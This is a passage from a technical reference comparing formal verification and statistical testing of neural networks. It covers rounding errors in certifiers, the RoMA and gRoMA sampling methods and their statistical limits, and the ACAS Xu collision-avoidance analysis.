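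Manino and colleagues are more pessimistic, and write that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs verifiers produce. However, the two papers they cite for this are the same ones they cite for adversaries who exploit numerical errors. False certificates due to rounding are probably rare for a normally trained network run in 32-bit arithmetic, except where the property only just holds.

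The risk grows as precision falls. When Murray ran the same three networks in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than before. Specialised AI hardware often uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for speed, so a proof about the real-number network deserves less trust on such hardware.

An attacker who controls the weights can create much larger errors. Murray altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search found a failure within the certified radius for 24 of those certified. For an altered CIFAR-10 classifier, it found failures for 7.9% of the certified images. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such weights, so the danger is mainly to people who download a network or buy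 one from a supplier they can't trust.

Without an attacker, bugs in the verifier are probably the most likely cause of a false proof at normal precision. Researchers have found such bugs in several leading tools.

### Certifiers with machine-checked code

One remedy is to prove that the verifier itself is correct. This is impractical for a large program such as α,β-CROWN, so Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, chose a much simpler method based on bounded sensitivity. Their program certifies an answer at radius ε if

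gap > L × ε,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the highest score and each other score. They wrote the program in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification.

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. One bug made L far too small for certain weights. In a demonstration, the earlier certifier reported that a digit classifier was correct and robust on 98.42% of test images at a large radius, yet they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made it certify any answer for which all the scores were equal, at any radius. The third flaw was a rounding error that could make L zero. Even when the code is right, Leino and colleagues' method for estimating L doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

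The verified program certifies almost as many ordinary digits as the old program, 95.74% of test images compared with 95.76%. Its preparation is slower, taking 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but each answer then takes only about 8 milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that the program handles only simple networks. Its CIFAR-10 classifier was correct and certified on 36% of test images, while more advanced networks with unverified certifiers reach 78% at the same radius.

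Tobler and colleagues left one gap open, because their proof treats the network as a real-number function. Murray, one of the three, closed it in 2026 by adding an allowance for rounding:

gap > L × ε + E.

E is a limit on how far rounding can move the scores, for the image and for every input within the radius. Murray can reduce E by running the network on the same image at higher precision and measuring the difference. The new method rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments, including those for the altered networks.

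| Task | Certified, ignoring the network's rounding | With worst-case allowance | With measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing images (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

For most tasks the effect is small, but on CIFAR-10 the worst-case allowance averaged slightly more than L × ε, so it more than doubled the gap a certificate required. Murray also cut preparation from 19 hours to about 20 seconds.

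But the new method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where accidental failures are most plausible. Its mathematics has a machine-checked proof, but the program that implements it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Engineers can therefore choose between verified code that ignores rounding in the network and unverified code that accounts for it. Neither covers hardware that departs from the standard rules for rounding.

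A more direct approach is to verify the code that implements the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no definite answer to the rest. About a fifth of their definite answers were wrong, so these tools aren't ready to provide evidence for a safety argument.

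### Proof logs and simpler arithmetic

Engineers can make a verifier produce evidence that a separate program checks, instead of proving the verifier itself correct. The competition already requires such evidence for refutations, in the form of a counterexample, but a tool that reports a proof only has to output the result.

A proof log would list the cases the verifier considered and the reason each bound holds. For the first small network in this reference, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the log would record a split at x = 0 and a bound of 1 on each half. A checker would confirm that the two halves cover the whole interval and that both bounds are right. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for a good split. An error in the search can waste time, but it can't make the checker accept a wrong bound.

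The main drawback is size, because a proof with a million cases needs a log that covers all of them. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing methods work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proof logs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a perfect log would confirm only the verifier's reasoning, so if that reasoning uses real-number arithmetic, the deployed program could still behave differently.

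*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) partly applies these ideas to a verifier called VeRAPAk. The paper proves the correctness of a model of the component that divides up the input region. Because the real component is written in Python, the paper also tests it with many generated inputs.

Fixed-point arithmetic deals with the mismatch itself by storing each value as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. The order of addition then doesn't affect the total, as long as the total fits in the available space. Multiplication still needs rounding, but Szász and colleagues point out that the error has a known limit, which makes practically sound verification possible. To use fixed-point arithmetic, engineers have to convert the network, prove that no value grows too large, and measure the network's accuracy again. The proof of the network's behavior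 also has to be about the converted network.

If engineers want to keep floating point, they can fix the processor, library, precision and order of addition, and verify the network for that combination. Fixing these may slow the network down, and any software update that changes the arithmetic could invalidate the proof.

### What tests on the real system add

Experience with ordinary verified software suggests that tests are most useful for checking the assumptions behind a proof and the code that connects the proved part to the rest of the system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate several servers and have machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs: 11 in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk, three in the verification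 tools, and two in the specifications. One server crashed because its developers had assumed that the operating system would always deliver a client's whole request at once. In more than eight months, they found no bugs in the proved protocols, whereas mature unverified systems had many. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, objected that the fair comparison is with other methods given the same resources. That is a good objection to claims that verification is the better use of resources, but the location of the bugs is still evidence of where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools aimed at the connections and assumptions, and these tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

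Neural networks have similar connections to the software around them. If a camera program supplies brightness values from 0 to 255 to a network that expects 0 to 1, a proof about the network is still correct but practically useless. A test of the complete system would probably expose the mistake in minutes. Tests on the real hardware also include the effects of rounding, so nobody has to model them. If 30,000 independent tests in the product's exact configuration all pass, the resulting upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate covers failures from all these causes.

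The tested configuration has to match the deployed one exactly, including the number of images processed at a time. On one graphics processor, the most easily triggered of Szász and colleagues' networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one. A tester who used batches of ten to save time would have approved a network that got almost every image wrong in a car that processes each camera image separately.

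Tests can also check the proof's assumptions directly. Engineers can run the deployed program and a high-precision version on the same inputs and compare the scores. The images don't need labels, so millions of comparisons are practical. Engineers can also check whether the values inside the network stay within the verifier's bounds, because any value outside them reveals a bug or a mismatch. The verifier ACT includes a check of this kind, although it still received ten penalties in 2026.

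These tests can miss a fault that appears only for rare inputs or in an environment nobody tried. The hardest of the altered networks behaved normally in all eight environments, so ordinary accuracy tests there would not have revealed the fault. If a supplier may have planted such a fault, engineers would do better to retrain the network themselves or convert it to simpler arithmetic than to run more tests.

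## How much can well-designed statistical testing establish?

Some researchers claim that random sampling gives as much assurance as proof, or more, for the same effort. Sampling needs only a network's outputs, so it works even if a supplier keeps the weights secret. The computing time depends on how many inputs the tester runs and how long each run takes, not on how many units a verifier would have to split. Sampling produces a failure rate, which is also how aviation safety targets are expressed.

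In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue that most applications can accept some risk, so engineers need to show that violations are rare enough, not that they never happen. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) draw a comparison with jet engines, which occasionally fail. Manufacturers use the average time between failures to show that the aircraft as a whole is safe.

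Testing takes less computation than verification. For the 77 vision-transformer problems that α,β-CROWN left unresolved in 2026, a tester could run 3,000 randomly altered copies of each image in a few seconds. If all of an image's copies passed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such alterations change the answer. This is a much weaker claim than a proof, but testing can provide a result of this kind for every image.

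Sampling takes little compute partly because it solves an easier problem than verification. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) shows that, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no fast sampling method can guarantee a small *relative* error on every network, such as being within 10% of the true failure rate however low it is. A few thousand samples can distinguish a failure rate of 30% from one of 35%, but distinguishing a rate of one in a billion from zero can be as hard as proving that the network never fails.

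### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) is a method for estimating how often small random disturbances make a classifier give a wrong answer. For one image, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, changing every colour value in each copy by a random amount up to a set limit. The main experiments used 1,000 copies and a limit of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.
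2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label. A copy counts as a failure only if this score exceeds a threshold, such as 60%, because the designers expect a system to warn its operator when its confidence is low.
3. Use a standard statistical test, the Anderson-Darling test, to check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).
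4. If they don't, apply the Box-Cox transform, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ and chooses λ to make the result as close to normal as possible. Then repeat the test. If it fails again, RoMA stops without an answer.
5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation, and work out how much of the fitted curve lies beyond the threshold.

For one image, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and RoMA estimated that 4.09% of altered copies would fail.

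Only the last step goes beyond counting failures. If the scores are normally distributed, it lets a tester estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample.

Levy and Katz tried RoMA on a VGG16 network, using the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The scores were normally distributed without a transform for only 1,282 images. With the transform, RoMA gave an answer for about 90% of all the images. The average failure rate ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats, which could matter to a regulator who cares more about some categories than others.

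These category averages are high enough to measure by counting failures directly, although Levy and Katz reject that method because failures are usually extremely sparse. With 1,000 images in each category and 1,000 copies of each image, a tester would expect thousands of failures per category. A direct count needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it would include the images for which RoMA gave no answer.

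### From one image to a whole category

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method to whole categories. Their tool draws a sample of images with a given label, discards those the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average may be from the true one. If n independent values all lie within a range of width R, the probability that their average is wrong by at least t is at most

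2 exp(−2nt²/R²).

One evaluation used a network with 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 100 images per category. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. With an allowed error of five percentage points, the calculated chance of a larger error was below 0.16% for every category and below 0.0005% for five of them.

Those probabilities depend on the choice of R. A robustness score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so R should be 1. With n = 100 and t = 0.05, the formula then gives an upper limit of 1.21 on the chance of error, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A 95% guarantee would take 738 images. The tool instead sets R to ten times the standard deviation of the scores in the sample. If the sample misses the images on which the network is fragile, the standard deviation and the calculated chance of error will both be too small.

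For example, suppose 5% of the images in a category had robustness near zero and the rest were perfect. A sample of 100 would miss all the fragile images 0.6% of the time, which would make the average about five points too high. The five-point tolerance is therefore reasonable, but the chance of exceeding it is higher than stated.

An error of five percentage points is also large compared with the failure rates involved. A score of 99.91% suggests that 0.09% of disturbances cause failures, but the tolerance allows a rate over 50 times higher. Because the tool discards misclassified images, the result also excludes the 6.3% of test images that the network gets wrong with no disturbance, and those mistakes would matter more for most uses.

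### The comparison with Exact Count

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checked RoMA's estimates against exact answers from Exact Count, a verification method introduced in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). Exact Count uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in a region violates the property, and then whether any input satisfies it. If both exist, it cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the unsafe pieces gives the exact share of the region that violates the property.

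The table converts the published robustness scores into failure rates. The networks in the first seven rows are synthetic, and the last row covers five networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

| Network | Failure rate, Exact Count | Failure rate, RoMA | Time, Exact Count | Time, RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 s | 487 s |
| Model 2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 s | 458 s |
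| Model 2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 s | 466 s |
| Model 5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| Model 5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| Model 5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 s | 444 s |
| Model 10_76 | none | 77.22% | over 24 hours | 465 s |
| ACAS Xu (five networks) | none | 0.82–2.79% | over 24 hours each | 616–915 s |

On the six networks where both methods finished, their results agree to within one percentage point. Exact Count was faster on two of them, but its running time varied widely. RoMA took about eight minutes on every synthetic network. On the other six networks, Exact Count reached the 24-hour limit, so there is no exact answer to compare with RoMA's.

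The comparison is good evidence for sampling in general, but weak evidence for RoMA in particular. Every failure rate that was computed exactly is above 10%. A tester can estimate rates that high by counting failures, and fewer than 10,000 random inputs give an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Networks this small can process that many inputs in a fraction of a second. RoMA's extra step is meant for failures too rare to count, and the comparison did not test it on such failures in any of the six networks.

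### What a 1% error means at 10⁻⁹

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) treats the agreement within 1% as confirmation that statistical methods can provide the assurance mission-critical systems need, but it can't confirm that for a target of 10⁻⁹. If an estimate of zero may be wrong by one percentage point, the true rate could be 10⁻², ten million times the target. An error of one point is acceptable for choosing between two networks, or when other safeguards catch most mistakes.

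RoMA's error could shrink as the failure rate falls, but that depends on the tail of the distribution. In a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 scores is usually only a little over three above it. The sample therefore doesn't show the shape of the tail between three and six standard deviations.

Even when scores are perfectly normal, a mean and standard deviation estimated from 1,000 samples are slightly uncertain. For a true rate of 10⁻⁹, that uncertainty alone produces estimates from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is precise enough for many purposes. A wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution can cause a much larger error. Suppose one disturbance in 100,000 triggers a separate fault, and the scores are otherwise normal. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing the fault, and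 RoMA could then estimate a rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is 10⁻⁵.

Passing the Anderson-Darling test means only that the sample contained no clear sign of a non-normal distribution. Levy and Katz say the test guarantees the soundness of the scores because it stops RoMA from treating other distributions as normal, but confidence scores can't exceed 1, so they are never exactly normal. The mismatch matters most in the tail.

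An example from slope engineering shows how large the error can be at much higher rates. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates the probability that a slope collapses. A standard curve fitted to the bulk of the simulations gave 2.4 × 10⁻³, which was 2.7 times the figure from simulations aimed at the failure region. The curve overestimated the risk here, but it would have underestimated it if the real tail had been thicker than the fitted one.

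Levy and colleagues also report a case where the normality test failed. They simulated typing errors in sentences given to two versions of a 110-million-parameter language model that classified each sentence as positive or negative. The scores weren't normal even after the Box-Cox transform. From 500 sentences, they estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%. They then tried every possible single-letter error in all 1,821 sentences and found true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values even though the scores weren't normal, but the models' failures were again common, at around 6%.

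### How many samples a bound needs

A tester can avoid assumptions about shape by running more samples. How many depends heavily on the method. Hoeffding's inequality for a simple pass rate gives

n = ln(2/0.05)/(2ε²)

samples for an error of at most ε at 95% confidence. The table compares this with the failure-free runs calculated earlier, which rule out a failure rate of the same size.

| Error, or failure rate to rule out | Samples by Hoeffding | Tests with no failures |
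|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 18,445 | 299 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.8 million | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 184 million | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

Hoeffding's formula requires the same number of samples however rare failures turn out to be. It has to cover a failure rate of 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample, so reducing the margin of error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many samples. Far fewer samples are needed if no test fails, but the tester can't know in advance that this will happen.

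*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible number of failures. At 95% confidence and an error of 0.01, it needs at most 9,701 samples instead of 18,445, and it is much narrower when failures are rare. If one of 30,000 tests fails instead of none, the upper limit on the failure probability rises only from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

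They also warn against the confidence interval in most textbooks, which relies on a normal approximation. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a sample of 500 contains no failures 61% of the time, and the textbook formula then gives an interval from zero to zero. In one of their experiments with a rare outcome, a 95% interval contained the right answer only about 39% of the time. Of ten software tools that let a user choose the precision in advance, only two used a method that reliably achieves its stated confidence. Statistical testing therefore has soundness problems too, although switching to a better formula is much easier than repairing a verifier.

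A tester who only needs to know whether a failure rate is below some limit can often stop early. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool, PROVERO, that does this. To decide whether a rate is below 10%, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, a standard calculation requires over 55 million samples. PROVERO first tries easier questions, such as whether the rate is clearly above 25%. If the true rate is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples. It assumes only that the samples are independent, and the researchers used it on image classifiers with up to 50 million units. But it saves almost no samples when the true rate is very close to the limit.

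### Making rare failures common

Rare-event methods need fewer tests because they concentrate them where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to violating the property. The tester draws random inputs, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, and copies them to restore the original number. Each copy then takes many small random steps, and the method rejects any step that takes the score below the current cut-off. The tester repeats this process until the cut-off reaches the point of failure. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the failure rate.

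The three-unit network from the start of this reference shows how this works. Its output y breaks the limit of 1.5 on about 0.019% of inputs between −1 and 1. With y as the score, the top 10% are the inputs within 0.1 of either end. The next two rounds narrow these to within 0.01 and then 0.001. In the last group about 18.7% of inputs fail, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.187 = 0.000187,

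which is correct. A thousand inputs per round would be enough to find nearly 200 failures.

Webb and colleagues tried splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. Formal verification had already shown that 172 were false and 328 true. Ordinary random sampling, with ten billion samples per property, found no counterexample for eight of the false ones. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for all 328 true ones. It typically took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for ordinary sampling. They also ran it on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

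With their settings, reaching a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take nine rounds and about 80 million runs, compared with the three billion passes needed in a failure-free campaign. But this reduction depends on the score rising as inputs get closer to a failure. If the fault in the three-unit network were a narrow spike at x = 0.5, the inputs around it would score only about 0.5. The first round would discard them, and the method would find the spike only if one of the original random inputs landed on it.

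The random steps can also get stuck. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, explain that when failures occur in several separate regions, the samples may all end up near one of them, which makes the estimate wrong. Their version of the method keeps samples in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adds that too few samples per round can make the result badly inaccurate. An estimate of zero from such a method is therefore weaker evidence than a long failure-free run of ordinary tests, because it also depends on how well the method explored.

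Importance sampling changes the distribution of the tests. If a tester makes some type of input 1,000 times more common than it is in use, each failure on such an input counts as one thousandth of a failure. In the slope study, 300 such simulations gave a failure probability between 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 12 × 10⁻⁴. Ordinary sampling would have needed nearly 50,000 simulations for similar precision. But the tester has to know roughly where the failures are. Levy and Katz point out that a few samples with very large weights can ruin the estimate, and Webb and colleagues avoid the method because it works poorly with many inputs.

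Recent research combines sampling with the techniques of verifiers. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits a network into cases, as a verifier does, to decide whether the network gives the right answer with at least 95% probability under random noise, but it estimates the probability of each case by sampling. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampled runs to tighten a verifier's bounds, which lets it handle some problems where ordinary verifiers fail. The tightened bounds have a small chance of being wrong, so the result is not a proof in the strict sense.

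The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into safe, unsafe and undecided parts, then calculates a range guaranteed to contain the probability of safe behaviour. Unlike Exact Count, it allows some inputs to be more likely than others. The result can be compared with a failure-rate target, provided the right input distribution is available.

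### A proposal to certify at 10⁻⁹

Levy and Perl want to use RoMA and gRoMA to certify AI systems. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and describe the disturbances a system must withstand. The developer would then test the system, which would pass only if an upper limit on its failure rate was below the authority's figure. Setting the figure before testing is a good idea, because otherwise developers may choose a standard their system already meets.

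Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They divide this limit among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They report no test results or sample size, and say only that the developer can calculate the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality. At the 99% confidence they mention, the developer would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. These would have to be separate photographs of pedestrians, not altered copies, because gRoMA applies the inequality to its average over images.

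Another problem is that RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image, whereas the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a single misread picture could stop the car from braking, the limit per picture would be about 10⁻¹⁴. A real system would probably combine several pictures, but then the tester would need to know how often errors occur together.

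Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic fault and that the normality assumption may fail. When it fails, they suggest looking for a similar set of disturbances for which the scores are normally distributed. For a language model, this could mean replacing words with similar ones instead of introducing typing errors. The resulting certificate might be valid, but it would not cover the typing errors that users make. The proposal would be more realistic with targets around 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ and ordinary failure counts instead of fitted curves.

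### When the inputs in service are different

An error in the operational profile can change the estimated failure rate by a large factor. Suppose a detector fails on one in 100,000 images by day and one in 1,000 at night. If 1% of the test images come from night driving, the expected failure rate in testing is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If 20% of actual driving is at night, the rate on the road is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times higher.

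A tester who measures the two rates separately can correct the total once the true mix is known. If no type of input is more than k times as common in service as in the tests, the failure rate in service is at most k times the tested rate. This bound doesn't cover situations that the tests left out. If those make up 1% of demands, even a perfect test record can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. A proof has the same gap if its input set omits those situations, although a change in the mix of inputs within the set doesn't affect the proof.

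The disturbances in the tests may also be unrealistic. RoMA's experiments change each colour value independently, and Levy and Katz give scratched lenses and communication faults as examples of random disturbances. But a scratch changes a few neighbouring pixels a lot. Independent noise also tends to cancel out. If a unit adds up the 3,072 colour values of a small image, independent random changes of up to 0.04 in each value typically move the total by about 1.3, while brightening every value by 0.04 moves it by 123. A network could pass billions of tests with independent noise and still fail in mild glare.

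A local robustness proof with a limit of 0.04 covers the noise and the uniform brightening, because every image altered in these ways lies within the limit, but it doesn't cover the scratch. Both verification and testing can also address larger pixel changes. This is easier for testers, who can photograph real scenes through a scratched lens without describing the scratch mathematically.

The case for proof remains clearest against attackers, who look for the coordinated changes that random noise almost never produces. Levy and Katz exclude attacks from RoMA's scope, and Webb and colleagues warn that their method may miss the counterexamples an attacker would use. Random tests can still help compare networks. PROVERO's developers measured the largest disturbance at which fewer than about one in 1,000 random changes fooled a network. This measure correlated strongly with the size of the changes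 that two standard attacks needed, though the correlation may not hold for a new attack.

### Labels and repeated tests

Altered copies of an image need no new labels, because the tester assumes that the right answer hasn't changed. This makes RoMA's tests easy to run in large numbers, but testing a million altered copies of ten photographs reveals very little about how the network will handle a different photograph. To establish how often a detector fails in use, the tester needs separate, labelled examples. If a person takes ten seconds to label each one, 30,000 take about two working weeks, and three billion would take over 900 years of continuous work.

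Labelling mistakes become a problem well before that. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect detector will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests, and somebody has to check each failure. Local robustness proofs for images also depend on correct labels, but proofs about distances and speeds in a collision-avoidance system usually don't.

Using the same images to test an updated network saves labelling, but if the developers have seen which images the old version failed on, they may have fixed those cases and little else. Fresh images avoid this problem but need new labels. A verifier can reuse the same specification for the new network, so re-verifying it mainly takes more computing time.

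Repeated testing also gives a bad network more chances to pass. Suppose a failure rate limit of 10⁻⁴ requires 29,956 tests without a failure. A network with a failure rate just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submits 14 such versions, each with fresh tests, there is about an even chance that at least one passes. An assessor therefore also needs to know about the failed attempts. Repeated attempts don't create this problem with a sound verifier, because it won't prove a false property however many versions the developer submits.

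## What happened when proof and testing were applied to the same system?

RoMA and Exact Count gave similar failure rates for small networks when both finished. Comparing proof and testing as ways to judge the safety of a whole system is harder, but ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, makes it possible. Researchers have run its networks through millions of simulated encounters, proved properties of their individual decisions, and tried to prove that they prevent collisions.

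### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and once a second gives the drone it protects one of five advisories. Four tell the drone to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees a second) or strongly (3 degrees a second). The fifth, "clear of conflict", means no turn is needed. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory.

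In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters to imitate the system's lookup table. They ran the network through 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and counted near mid-air collisions ("collisions" for short), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The network's collision rate was 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, compared with 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ for the table.

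That network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to equal altitude. When tested on a new set of 10 million encounters, the first version of the small networks had a collision rate of 1.85 × 10⁻⁴, about 25% higher than an updated table's. They traced the problem to a sudden jump in the table's scores, which the networks copied badly, and to adjustments the system makes to the scores during use. After they changed the training to deal with both, testing showed that the rate had fallen to 1.45 × 10⁻⁴, slightly below the table's 1.47 × 10⁻⁴.

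They acknowledged that simulating millions of states can't guarantee correct behaviour in all of them, and suggested using the verifier Reluplex.

### Ten properties of single decisions

The researchers behind *Reluplex* checked ten open-loop properties of a 45-network version of the system. (Their networks had 50 units in each layer and the ones Julian and colleagues describe had 45, so the two groups didn't examine exactly the same networks.)

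Two of the properties forbid the networks from advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The verifier proved both for all 42 networks they apply to. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Six properties apply to one network each. The verifier proved four of them, refuted one and ran out of time on the other.

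The refuted property covered encounters with large vertical separation in which the previous advisory was "weak left". It required the network to repeat that advice or report no conflict. After 11 hours, the verifier found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy.

The remaining property was false for 35 networks, but the property was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers later decided this was acceptable even for distant intruders.

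Verifiers have become much faster since then, but that doesn't make the ten properties better evidence of safety, because none of them is about collisions.

### Working backwards from a collision

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had proved that the aircraft stay apart in ten selected encounters, starting from small ranges of positions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove this for the whole operating range, which covers any angle of approach, drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds up to 1,200.

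The analysis made assumptions that favoured the system: the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once. It also checked for collisions only once a second. A system that fails under these conditions has a serious problem, but passing would be weaker evidence that it is safe, because real intruders turn and real sensors make errors.

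The method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one without analysing their internal units. It then works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into cells. The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory the drone was following.
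3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier region, and keep the states for which they really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, in which case the collision can't happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is the limit of the system's range, so an encounter could begin there and end in the collision.
5. Replay any such encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, make the grid finer and try again.

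The first grid had 4 cells for position, 11 for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. With five possible previous advisories and two types of encounter (level flight and changing vertical separation), this gave 1,267,200 starting partitions.

Working backwards saves most of the effort, because the computer ignores encounters that end safely. Bak and Tran proved that continued refinement eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one.

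### The collisions it found

The search found real collision scenarios, usually in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one, a drone flying at 140 feet per second meets an intruder flying at 1,113. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to avoid it. Extending that range might prevent the collision.

In another, more worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour) approaches a drone from behind. The drone, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turn it back, and the aircraft pass within 254 feet of each other. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the drone had flown straight.

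A comparison of collision rates can hide this kind of failure. If a system prevents 100 collisions and causes 10, its overall rate improves, and an assessor who sees only that rate won't learn about the 10. Bak and Tran criticize the usual risk measure for this reason. The measure is still valid, since fewer collisions overall is a benefit, but engineers would want to find and fix the causes of the 10.

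In a third case, the networks switch from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. The intruder's measured direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, from one end of the input's range to the other, although the physical situation has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause, which gives engineers something specific to fix.

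They also proved safety under narrower conditions. Using a finer grid for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the computer checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no route to a collision. When they extended the range down to 950, they found a real collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second. With the drone's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, they proved safety for all 38,400 partitions in about a minute.

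Both proofs apply only to the rounded system. Engineers could extend them to the product by installing the rounding step with the networks, and Bak and Tran expect that this would usually reduce performance only slightly. The once-a-second check is a bigger limitation at high speeds. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

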